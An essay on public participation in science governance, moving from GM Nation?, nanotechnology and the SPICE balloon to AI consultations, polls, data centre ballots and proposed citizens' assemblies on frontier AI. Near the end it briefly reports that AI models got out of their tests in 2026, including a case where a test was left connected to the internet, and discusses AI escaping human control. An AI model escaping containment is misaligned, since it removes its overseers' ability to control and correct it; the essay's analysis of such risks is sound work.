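The British academic David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge had large engineering projects in mind, but *Open Engagement* argues that the dilemma is increasingly relevant to the biosciences.

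Wilsdon and Willis give the example of electricity. In the 1880s Thomas Edison was installing small generators in New York homes and offices, but lost the fight for investment to supporters of a central grid. A country that wanted to return to small generators today would have to change its power stations, its planning rules and the design of its buildings.

Upstream engagement deals with only half of Collingridge's dilemma, because people who meet early have more influence but know as little about a technology's effects as everyone else. Supporters can answer that discussing purposes requires less forecasting than discussing risks. This is partly true, but it is hard to say whether you want a technology without some idea of what it will do. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct later.

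A lack of foresight isn't always the problem, either. Wilsdon and Willis point out that the dangers of working with asbestos were documented by 1898, about a century before the European Union banned it.

### GM Nation?

In 2001 an official advisory commission recommended that the British government hold a public debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. The government agreed and ordered a scientific review and an economic study to go with it. An independent board ran the debate, called GM Nation?, from 3 June to 18 July 2003. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* gives the debate's budget as £500,000, which many people thought too little.

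The official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe four main parts.

| Part | Who took part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary workshops | Nine groups of 16 to 20 people, eight of them with no prior involvement in the issue | To find out which questions ordinary people would ask |
| Open meetings | About 20,000 people at six national events, about 40 regional ones and over 600 local ones | To let anyone take part |
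| Questionnaire | 36,553 replies, on paper and online | To record opinions |
| Closed groups | 77 people in ten groups, recruited to reflect the population | To compare the wider public with people who had chosen to attend |

Just over half of the people who filled in the questionnaire wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. But anyone could fill it in, so the evaluators commissioned a nationally representative survey of 1,363 people. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. The open debate had clearly attracted people with strong views. An opposition spokesman treated those people as representative of the whole country when he told Parliament that the debate had shown 90% of the public to be against growing GM crops.

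The survey did not show public enthusiasm for GM food, though. Of those interviewed, 85% thought that not enough was known about its long-term effects on health.

The closed groups met twice, two weeks apart, and in between their members read about GM crops and kept diaries. By the second meeting they were more convinced of the possible medical benefits but also more worried about the risks. They wanted to delay the crops rather than ban them permanently. Their increased worry is some evidence against the deficit model, which predicts that learning more would reassure people, but the groups had only 77 members and the organisers supplied some of the reading.

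On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that she opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape tested in large field trials but approved one type of GM maize, subject to conditions (Hansard, 2004). Asked what the point of the debate had been, she replied that the advisory commission had never intended it as a referendum. She also said that people wanted caution and strong regulation, and that her rules provided both.

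Rowe and colleagues concluded that the debate had only a minor influence. This is probably right, because Beckett's decisions on the three crops followed the results of farmland wildlife trials that had begun years earlier. Three weeks later Bayer, the only company with permission to grow the maize, abandoned it. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports that the company said government constraints had made the crop uneconomic. People who had filled in forms against GM crops therefore got much of what they wanted, but it isn't clear that their responses caused this.

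According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), the debate's own report noted that some people suspected the exercise was "only a camouflage" for a decision the government had already made. Yet *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon, 2004) reports that 77% of people in the representative survey thought debates like this would be useful for other new technologies.

### Nanotechnology

Wilsdon and Willis thought the biggest flaw in GM Nation? was that it came after companies had developed the crops. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials measured in billionths of a metre, looked like a chance to start earlier. In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report calling for a public debate before people took fixed positions.

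A survey of 1,005 people, commissioned for the report that January, found that only 19% could give any definition of nanotechnology. Most of those who could define it expected it to improve life. Opinion polls are of little use when four-fifths of people can't define the subject. But Nick Pidgeon, who worked on the report, says that people in workshops soon raised sensible questions, such as which institutions they could trust to control the technology. They were also keen on what it might do for them.

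Several small dialogues followed. In 2005 about 20 residents of Halifax, in the north of England, questioned experts over several weeks as members of NanoJury UK. The sponsors were a Cambridge University research centre, Greenpeace, *The Guardian* and Newcastle University. The jurors' recommendations included safety testing and clear labels, but no government department had commissioned the jury or promised to act on its advice.

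A dialogue in 2008 had more effect. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which distributes public money for research, held workshops in several cities before funding work on nanotechnology in healthcare. Participants liked devices that would help people prevent or detect illness, but were less keen on ones that would diagnose and treat a patient automatically. The council took these preferences into account when it decided what to fund.

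The wider debate covered less than Wilsdon and Willis had hoped. They complained that even the 2004 report gave priority to risk and treated public involvement as one more input to a process that experts had designed. The physicist Richard Jones wrote on his blog, Soft Machines, that the debate focused too much on whether tiny particles were toxic. He also regretted that the companies using nanotechnology were almost absent from it.

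Nanotechnology did not become "the next GM" that officials had feared. The dialogues may have helped, but most people never heard of them. Nanotechnology was also used in many unrelated products, from sunscreen to electronics, so opponents had no single crop or company to campaign against.

### The SPICE balloon

SPICE was a £1.6 million British project to study whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. Spraying particles for this purpose is a form of geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate. The researchers planned a small outdoor test of the equipment. The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project* describes a hose that would pump 100 kilograms of water an hour up to a balloon tethered at a height of one kilometre.

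Hardly anyone thought the water was dangerous. But the EPSRC, one of the funders, had made the test conditional on passing a review called a "stage gate". National Academies slides list the reviewers as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from civil society. In September 2011, shortly after the researchers announced the test, the EPSRC postponed it because the researchers had not done enough to discuss its wider implications with the public. More than 50 campaign groups signed an open letter against the project.

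In May 2012 the researchers cancelled the test themselves. They said that geoengineering research had too few rules and that one investigator had applied for a patent on related technology, which could create a conflict of interest. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, told Physics World that the council had also taken too long to decide and that "we've had enough of waiting".

In the project's public workshops, by contrast, almost all the participants were willing to let the balloon test go ahead, though very few were comfortable with using the technology to cool the planet. If the council had treated the workshops as a vote, the test would have gone ahead. The participants thought that the test and the technology were separate questions, while the campaigners feared that the test would lead to the technology being used.

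So the public did not stop the test. The review gave the researchers and their critics time to raise questions that an ordinary safety check would have missed, including who would own the technology. Participants at Asilomar did not discuss Stanford's patent application in this way.

### How dialogue became routine

The government had meanwhile set up a programme, Sciencewise, to help departments and agencies consult the public about science. Pallett and Chilvers trace its history in *STS and democracy co-produced?*. Sciencewise started in 2004 and at first funded some fairly experimental projects, such as a card game for discussing climate change. By about 2006 it had settled on a standard method. Organisers recruited small groups of people who reflected the population and had no particular interest in the subject. Groups in different parts of the country met experts, then came together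 for a final workshop. Ten of the 13 dialogues active between 2005 and 2010 closely followed this pattern.

Standard methods made it easier for civil servants to commission dialogues. They also suited large market research companies, which took much of the work away from charities and independent organisers.

Pallett and Chilvers credit the dialogues with traceable effects on policy, including a 2014 change to the regulation of animal research and the decision to allow, in limited circumstances, a fertility treatment that uses DNA from three people to prevent inherited disease. But ministers also had scientific advice on the treatment, and Parliament had to approve it. A dialogue can more easily appear to affect policy when its participants broadly agree with what officials already want to do.

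After the change of government in 2010, Sciencewise survived cuts that closed many other public bodies, but its method lost influence. Ministers cared more about economic arguments. Some officials became interested in analysing what people were already saying online, which seemed likely to be quicker and cheaper than recruiting them for a weekend. Sciencewise also became more flexible, and in 2013 it supported a dialogue on bioenergy that scientists and community groups could run themselves with a pack of cards.

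STS scholars advised Sciencewise, evaluated its projects and sometimes depended on the same funders, so they were not outside observers. Pallett did her doctoral research on the programme. She and Chilvers argue that funders mostly wanted the public to accept new technologies, and that this shaped what British STS scholars studied.

### Were the institutions listening?

Participants in GM Nation? chose themselves. Sciencewise avoided this by recruiting people with no stake in the subject, but a social scientist involved in the programme complained that this excluded patient groups and others who had taken the trouble to learn about a science. The same rule would have excluded the AIDS activists. Organisers need a representative sample to learn what the country thinks, but to find overlooked problems they should also hear from people who care enough to turn up.

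The complaint that dialogues rarely change policy is mostly fair, but an elected government can't be bound by whoever attends a meeting. Wilsdon and Willis accept that politicians have to make the final decision, but ask the government to explain beforehand how it will use the results. The government did not do this for GM Nation?, whose evaluators didn't receive a final list of its objectives until after the first workshop.

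Wynne argued in 2006 that institutions had started consulting the public without questioning their own aims. They asked people about the consequences of an innovation but assumed that everyone agreed on the reasons for it. A year earlier, Leach, Scoones and Wynne had similarly argued in *Introduction* that research meant to lead to new products had largely escaped public accountability because companies usually controlled it.

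The government's ten-year science strategy of 2004 supports Wynne's argument. It promised "upstream" debate, but partly to keep public scepticism from holding technologies back later. The same strategy created a board to guide up to £178 million of public spending on technology. Its members were to be mainly senior business leaders, and Wilsdon and Willis saw little or no room on it for the public. The board would have been an obvious place to start if the government had wanted the public to help choose the aims of research.

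An official could reasonably argue that a workshop of 40 people has no right to replace the aims voters choose for the government at elections, and so should not make the decision. That argument is a weaker reason for keeping the question off the agenda, because few people vote on the basis of research funding.

### Responsible innovation

In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten turned these lessons into a framework for "responsible innovation" with four dimensions, using SPICE as their main example.

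- **Anticipation** means thinking through what a technology might lead to, including uses its inventors don't intend. The SPICE reviewers wanted this for geoengineering as well as for the balloon.
- **Inclusion** means involving the public and other outsiders early, as in the nanotechnology dialogues.
- **Reflexivity** means that researchers and funders examine their own aims and assumptions. This is close to what Wynne said was missing.
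- **Responsiveness** means being able and willing to change course as a result, which was the main weakness of GM Nation?.

The EPSRC adopted a version of the framework that year. Funders can use it to ask researchers better questions, but researchers can also fill in a form about all four dimensions without changing their work.

### The campaign against "Terminator" seeds

The activist group RAFI campaigned, uninvited, against the "Terminator" seeds Jasanoff discusses. The seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture received the patent on the method in March 1998. It would add a gene for a toxin that killed the next generation of seed before it could sprout. The company would switch the system on by treating the seed with a chemical before selling it.

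RAFI's campaign appealed to farmers who saved their own seed, especially in poorer countries. In October 1999 Monsanto, which had been trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised not to sell sterile seeds. The next year, governments that had joined the UN's biodiversity convention recommended against field trials.

The campaign was upstream in Wilsdon and Willis's sense because it came years before there was a product. It also dealt directly with ownership, which official exercises tended to avoid. RAFI could choose its own question and keep asking it without anyone's permission.

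But nobody had elected RAFI, and many of the farmers it spoke for had probably never heard of it. Campaigners also have little reason to present opposing arguments. Sterile seed could have helped stop modified genes from spreading to other crops and wild plants, much as Sydney Brenner's weakened bacteria were supposed to die outside the laboratory. A citizens' panel would probably have heard that argument and might still have rejected the seeds.

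### When did engagement matter?

Engagement had the most effect when someone with the power to act was waiting for the result before deciding. The EPSRC could choose which kind of medical device to fund and could withhold permission for the SPICE test. The Halifax jurors may have thought just as carefully, but they had no such decision to influence.

Beckett had plenty of power, but that was not enough, because European rules required governments to judge GM crops by their risks to health and the environment. Participants in GM Nation? were also worried about the power of multinational companies, but she could hardly refuse a type of maize for that reason. Organisers therefore need to check before they start whether the decision-maker is allowed to act on the kind of answer people are likely to give.

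Money and time mattered too, though probably less. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) quotes the evaluation team's leader as saying that such debates need careful design, no rush and "probably" a little more money. A longer GM Nation? might have reached more undecided people, but it would still have taken place after the companies had developed their crops and under the same European rules.

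Monsanto did not have to consult anyone about sterile seeds. It gave in because it was already unpopular and the campaign was damaging its other business. Uninvited groups can sometimes make themselves heard this way, but such pressure works best when a company has a reputation to lose and can do without the product.

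## What have members of the public said when asked about AI?

The most useful British consultations worked because an official was waiting for the results. Few consultations about AI have had an official waiting for them. The table lists the main AI consultations.

| Exercise | Who took part | How organisers found them | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11 people | By lot | What should happen next with AI |
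| Collective Constitutional AI, US, 2023 | About 1,000 people | Recruited to reflect the adult population | Rules for a chatbot |
| Meta's Community Forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people each time, in several countries | Recruited in each country | How chatbots should treat users |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people | By lot | What the European Union should do about AI |
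| Taiwanese assembly, 2024 | 447 people | Chosen to match the population, after text messages to 200,000 random numbers | Scam advertisements made with AI |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Over 1,000 people in several countries | Recruited online | Which chatbot answers they preferred |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries | Claude users who agreed to talk | How they use AI and what they hope for |

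### Citizens' panels

Connected by Data, a British campaign group, ran the People's Panel in the week of the first AI Safety Summit, where ministers and company executives discussed the misuse of powerful models and loss of control. The panel's members spent four days at public events in London around the summit, questioned speakers and wrote recommendations.

The panel's members could ask what AI was for because nobody had given them a product to adjust. They wanted training for people whose jobs would change, and a global body of citizens, experts and governments to govern AI. Such a body could also deal with the dangers on the summit's agenda, but the panel paid more attention to work and to who would be left out. The government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to reply. Eleven people can't represent a country, but the panel showed that newcomers can produce sensible recommendations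 in four days.

The Belgian panel had the backing of its government, which held the presidency of the EU Council in early 2024. The panel met over three weekends, starting that February, and its members could discuss almost anything about AI. They thought AI could be useful but needed close supervision, and they wanted people to learn more about it. But the EU had already decided much of what the government was asking them about. Negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament passed it in March, while the panel was still meeting.

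The Taiwanese assembly considered a narrower question and had more effect. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says that participants sat at tables of ten and each had to convince the other nine before an idea could go forward. They favoured making online platforms verify who buys advertisements and pay for losses if they don't. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with duties of this kind. Tang is describing Tang's own project, and a law against scams might have passed anyway. Still, none of the leading AI companies' safety frameworks has a threshold for the harm the participants addressed.

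### Company consultations

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to create a version from public input. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. Anthropic then trained one model on the principles participants agreed on and another on its own.

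About half the ideas in the public's and Anthropic's sets of principles overlapped. The public's principles put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the model guided by the public's principles was less biased in some areas. She takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single comparison, and a second set of principles written by Anthropic's staff might have done just as well.

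Participants could adjust the chatbot but could not question whether Anthropic should build one, because that objection could not be written as a rule for the chatbot. Anthropic later added a principle on disability from the exercise to Claude's constitution. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts. Landemore complains that the company did not ask the tens of millions of people who use Claude.

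Meta held forums on questions such as how open a chatbot should be with users and how long a company should keep their data. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped Meta run the first forum in 2022, on bullying in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. After reporters revealed Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots, Siu (2025), the lab's associate director, wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a small group of people still often decides such rules behind closed doors.

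In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of asking the public about AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it achieved very little for a company of OpenAI's reach. The 2025 survey was more modest and had a clearer result. People ranked different answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI compared their choices with its written rules for how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of those they disagreed with. It rejected other changes they wanted, including more freedom to produce political messages for particular audiences, because it was more worried than they were about the risk of mass persuasion.

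When Claude interviewed people for Anthropic, their common worries included unreliable answers and AI's effect on jobs. The company's framework has no threshold for either. The interviews left out people who refuse to use Claude, who may well have had different worries.

People who are asked how a chatbot should talk to them are unlikely to bring up biological weapons, so their answers don't show that the public doesn't care about the catastrophes in the companies' threat models. Pollsters have asked more directly about danger.

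### Polls on slowing down

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
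| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

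CBS and Quinnipiac both asked what companies should do, about a week apart, and their totals for slowing or stopping differ by 22 points. The margins of error, 2.5 and 3.5 points, are too small to explain this. The difference probably comes from the wording, because Quinnipiac gave people a reason to stop and implied that the stop would be temporary, while CBS asked only about speed. Many of the 30% who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll may have wanted safety tests more than a halt.

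Answers also differed by party in the CBS poll, where 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. In the other three polls with figures by party, most Republicans also said AI was moving too fast.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. The pause question covered both, so it is hard to know how someone who objects only to data centres would have answered. Quinnipiac found that 86% would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

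Frazier (2026) warns in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of what people would think of particular proposals. For instance, none of the five questions Hendrix compares mentions China, President Trump's main argument against slowing down. Support for slowing down might fall if they did. But the general direction is clear, because no more than 8% of respondents in any of the five polls wanted AI to move faster or thought it was moving too slowly.

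### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, many Americans voted on part of the AI industry, although nobody had set out to consult them. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Unlike participants in the company consultations, these voters could refuse the project. Capital B reported that opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no thresholds for any of these.

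The results are weaker evidence of what people think about AI itself, since someone can use ChatGPT every day and still not want a data centre next door. Measures also tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organised, so the near-sweep probably exaggerates how hostile the whole country is. A company that loses in one town can try another, but if enough towns refuse, finding sites will take longer, and the votes could slow AI development more than any citizens' panel has.

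### What happens to objections on paper

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why public bodies so often consult people and then carry on as before. They argue that an institution can only account for what it has recorded, and that it chooses the categories before anyone speaks. It can easily record attendance figures and worries about data security, but it has no category for "don't build this", so the most serious objections go unrecorded. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, after the political scientist James Scott's argument that states simplify society to administer it. They looked for it in 22 documents from three American cases.

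In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using an algorithm that scores families when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to a hotline. County officials wrote that community engagement had been a priority and mentioned six meetings. Pandey and Saxena found that the "community" was made up of agency staff, service providers, foundations and a family court judge. The documents don't list any of the families scored by the tool among the participants.

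In separate research, affected families objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the team that built the algorithm, co-authored that research, so at least one developer knew about the objection by 2019. Even so, the official documents do not discuss it. The ethics reviewers looked mainly at accuracy, and wrote that it was hard to conceive of an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool.

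Police in Detroit had used facial recognition since 2017 under a contract that the city council never approved. When the council voted on extending the contract in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told councillors that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. James Tate, a councillor, explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference to weigh against another.

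This is their least convincing case. Their source for the meeting is a local radio station's report, which can't show how the council's own records classified what Petty said. The council may also have understood her and disagreed. Their argument about the ordinance that followed in 2021 is more convincing. The ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology, but makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

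Oakland, California, did better. Before the city acquires surveillance technology, its council must consider the advice of an independent privacy commission and decide that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute this partial success to four conditions: a power of refusal set out in advance by law, a commission outside the police department, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reviews. However, only the elected council can refuse a technology, and the commission can only advise it. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of failing to provide documents they had requested.

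Three cases cannot show how common the trap is, and Pandey and Saxena chose these three because they differed from one another. But their account fits Collective Constitutional AI well, since Anthropic could use an opinion only if it was expressed as a rule for a chatbot.

Pandey and Saxena's complaint about Allegheny is harder to apply to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of software that helps a Dutch city decide who gets welfare. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues deliberately worked with intermediaries, reasoning that people harmed by a system often need expert help to make their case. The eight participants were city staff, ombudsmen and people from civil society groups. They identified hazards that were not apparent from the city's public register of algorithms alone, including that people might be unable to contest a wrong decision. Pandey and Saxena could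 fairly ask what welfare claimants would have added.

### Is weak influence better than none?

The charge that participation is for show is strongest when an institution defends a decision by truthfully saying that it consulted the community, even though nothing anyone said could have changed the outcome. Pandey and Saxena cite a survey of more than 80 papers on participation in AI design, in which most projects consulted people without sharing control. They add that being heard repeatedly without getting a real answer is itself a harm. After years of campaigning, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted".

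Defenders can reply that a little influence is better than none. OpenAI changed some of its rules, and Detroit's police now need a public vote for ordinary purchases. Landemore makes a similar argument, noting that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them rather than discarding them. Her example also supports the opposing view, because women won the vote largely by organising against the governments that excluded them. Pandey and Saxena likewise advise communities to build power outside the institution.

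The reply works when people would otherwise have had no say, but not when a consultation replaces something stronger, such as a lawsuit or a law. There is little sign that the companies' consultations in 2023 did this, since Congress was not close to passing a law on how chatbots should behave. That could change if companies started citing their consultations as a reason for government not to regulate them.

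Some people inside the field also think participation is too weak. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners concluded, among other things, that the communities most affected by AI have too few ways to take part. Connected by Data, which ran the British panel, is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

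### An assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal appears in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), published in the magazine *Noema* in September. The article starts from the fact that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both just said the industry should pace itself, yet the race continued.

Landemore and Tang think the AI race resembles the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each should slow down only if they think there is more than a 60% chance that the other will too. Neither has to be forced to slow down, but each needs good evidence about what the other is doing.

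Landemore and Tang say that verification is needed, along with a witness whom every side believes. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies can supply some of the verification. But the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they use, so a rival government has little reason to trust their verdict. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

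In an essay the month before, Landemore had described how a global deliberation might work. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and this stage could produce a draft within months. Smaller numbers of people would then debate the draft with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which the UN could convene. The result would have moral force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it. She admits that the chatbots might distort the first stage, because *The Economist* found that AI models often hold more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with.

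The proposal depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing while the other side slows down were worth 12 instead of 6, each side would race even if it were certain the other would slow down. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness would not end it. Trump seems to see the race this way, since he told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Austin reports that Trump also threatened AI companies with the government's criminal and regulatory powers if they tried to slow down.

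It is also unclear why the American or Chinese government would trust the assembly. An assembly of 1,000 people that reflected the world's population would have about 40 American members and 170 Chinese ones. American officials might not accept its word on whether China was keeping to a deal, particularly if the Chinese members had to go home to a government that punishes dissent. The members also could not see inside a data centre, so they would depend on the same evaluators as everyone else, whose reports companies can redact.

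*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes dividing the work between assemblies and specialists, which might help. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, because these questions benefit from slow discussion, and they don't need to diagnose technical incidents. An assembly could therefore set the level of risk that would justify a slowdown, and specialists could judge whether a model had reached it. This would be a sensible role, but it differs somewhat from the one Landemore and Tang have in mind, in which the assembly acts as a witness and has to keep watching.

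The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a related objection to Landemore's earlier work. It argues that assemblies of this kind usually disband after a limited time, and that scholars should pay more attention to lasting groups of citizens who can keep up the pressure. A permanent assembly with rotating members would partly answer this objection.

DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argued for local and regional engagement on AI when others were calling for a global assembly. The votes on data centres support this argument, since the voters knew their own water supply and had a real decision to make. However, local votes cannot determine how fast a company like Anthropic trains its next model.

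## Can public participation help with dangers nobody has experienced?

Americans who voted on data centres knew their own electricity bills, and the Cumbrian farmers had handled sheep for decades. But nobody has lived with an AI that has permanently escaped human control. If the public should take part because people know things that experts miss, there may be no reason to ask them about this danger.

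A mistake might also be impossible to undo. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, describes Nick Bostrom's image of inventions as balls drawn from an urn. Most are beneficial or at least not catastrophic, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Sundaram points out that the market can't correct such a mistake, because no insurer can pay out after humanity is extinct. In most of the cases where affected people corrected experts, the correction also came after the fact. Robodebt's victims went to court after they had received false debts, and the farmers learned how rough the caesium measurements were by watching them. If society gets only one attempt, it seems safer to leave the decision to the people best at predicting what will happen.

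### What could the public know?

Experts have no direct experience of the danger either. The biologists at Asilomar had to rate hypothetical hazards, and admitted relying partly on intuition. AI researchers are in a better position, since they can experiment on current models, and the models that got out of their tests in 2026 have given them some experience of failed containment.

Other people can draw on comparable cases. *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (Wynne, 2019) quotes an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001. A member of a government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that assessed GM crops whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair asked which unknowns. The commission member replied that nobody could specify them in advance, and that people could only go on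 their experience of other technologies. The chair would not consider "imaginings from some fevered brow".

The chair had a point, because a laboratory can't test for a danger nobody has described. But it was practical to warn ministers that the committee's advice did not cover such dangers, as the commission member had suggested.

People's experience of other technologies can probably teach them more about how institutions behave than about the hazards of a new technology. The farmers remembered the secrecy after the 1957 fire and had good reason to doubt official reassurances, but that memory also led some to blame Sellafield for all the caesium.

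Some people have more specific knowledge of the ordinary places that an AI that escaped control would have to act through, such as banks, hospitals and data centres. A technician may know whether anyone on the night shift could cut the power, and a nurse knows how long a ward can manage without its computers. People also have experience of some proposed remedies. Bostrom considers much stronger surveillance and global government as ways to prevent the invention of a technology that would by default destroy civilisation, though he concedes that they may not be desirable overall. People who have lived in a police state could describe what heavy surveillance does to daily life.

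### Different ways of not knowing

Wynne (1992), in *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, distinguished four conditions that officials tend to treat as one. Under risk, people know what might happen and how likely it is. Under uncertainty, they know what might happen but not how likely it is. Under ignorance, they don't know some of the important outcomes, so they can't ask the right questions. Under indeterminacy, the outcome depends on conditions nobody fully controls, including what people do.

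Andy Stirling, a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex, arranged similar categories in a grid in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*. One axis is how much people know about the possible outcomes, and the other is how much they know about their probabilities. One box is for ambiguity, where people disagree about what the outcomes mean or whether they are harmful. The last column of the table below gives an AI danger for each box.

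| Condition | Outcomes | Probabilities | AI danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known | A transcription program mishears drug doses. A hospital can check a sample of recordings and count the errors. |
| Uncertainty | Known | Unknown | A novice makes a known virus with a chatbot's help. |
| Ambiguity | Disputed | Known | People grow attached to chatbots. A company can count them, but people disagree about whether the attachment is harmful. |
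| Ignorance | Unknown | Unknown | Millions of AI agents deal with one another and produce effects that nobody has thought of. |

Strictly speaking, nobody can give an example of ignorance, because a danger that someone can name is no longer completely unknown. People can at most point to where surprises seem likely.

The grid has no separate category for indeterminacy, but Anthropic's testing incidents are a good example of it. An estimate of whether a model could break out of a sealed test was of little use once someone had left the test connected to the internet.

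Wynne's main example of ignorance is the damage done to the ozone layer by CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Regulators approved them in the 1960s without knowing they would drift into the stratosphere and react there. The scientist James Lovelock wrote in 1973 that CFCs in the air posed no conceivable hazard (Wynne dates a similar remark to 1979). In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

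In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone. They worked this out from theory and laboratory measurements before anyone had seen the damage. Public consultation would not have produced that warning. The case is a good argument for listening to dissenting specialists, and it shows that people can sometimes foresee an unprecedented danger by reasoning about it.

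### Can anyone put a number on losing control?

An AI escaping human control falls into more than one category. Researchers can describe some ways it could happen but disagree widely about the odds, which is uncertainty. Nobody knows what a system far more capable than any human would do, which is closer to ignorance.

Many people in AI safety still give probabilities for dangers nobody has experienced. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018), in *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, report that Bayesian statisticians defend this practice by treating a probability as a person's degree of belief and holding that such numbers are the only coherent way to compare options whose results are uncertain. Other theorists answer that sometimes there is no firm basis for any number. The Bayesians are right that nobody can avoid the problem by declining to give a probability, because a company that releases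 a model has acted as if the danger were small enough, whether or not anyone wrote down a figure.

Stirling mainly objects to experts who present a single answer as definitive. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, but the results differed by several orders of magnitude from one study to another. Taken together, the studies could be used to justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

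He mentions rules for making decisions without a probability, such as minimising regret. Suppose a company can release a model now or spend a year making it safe. Waiting loses 10 units of benefit whatever happens. Releasing it now loses nothing if people can control the model and 1,000 units if they can't. A company that trusts its estimate of the odds should release now only if the chance of losing control is below 1%, because 1% of 1,000 is 10.

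If it has no such estimate, it can work out how much worse each choice might turn out than the best alternative. Delaying could turn out at most 10 worse, while releasing the model could turn out 990 worse, because delay would have meant a loss of 10 anyway. It should therefore delay, since that choice has the smaller maximum regret.

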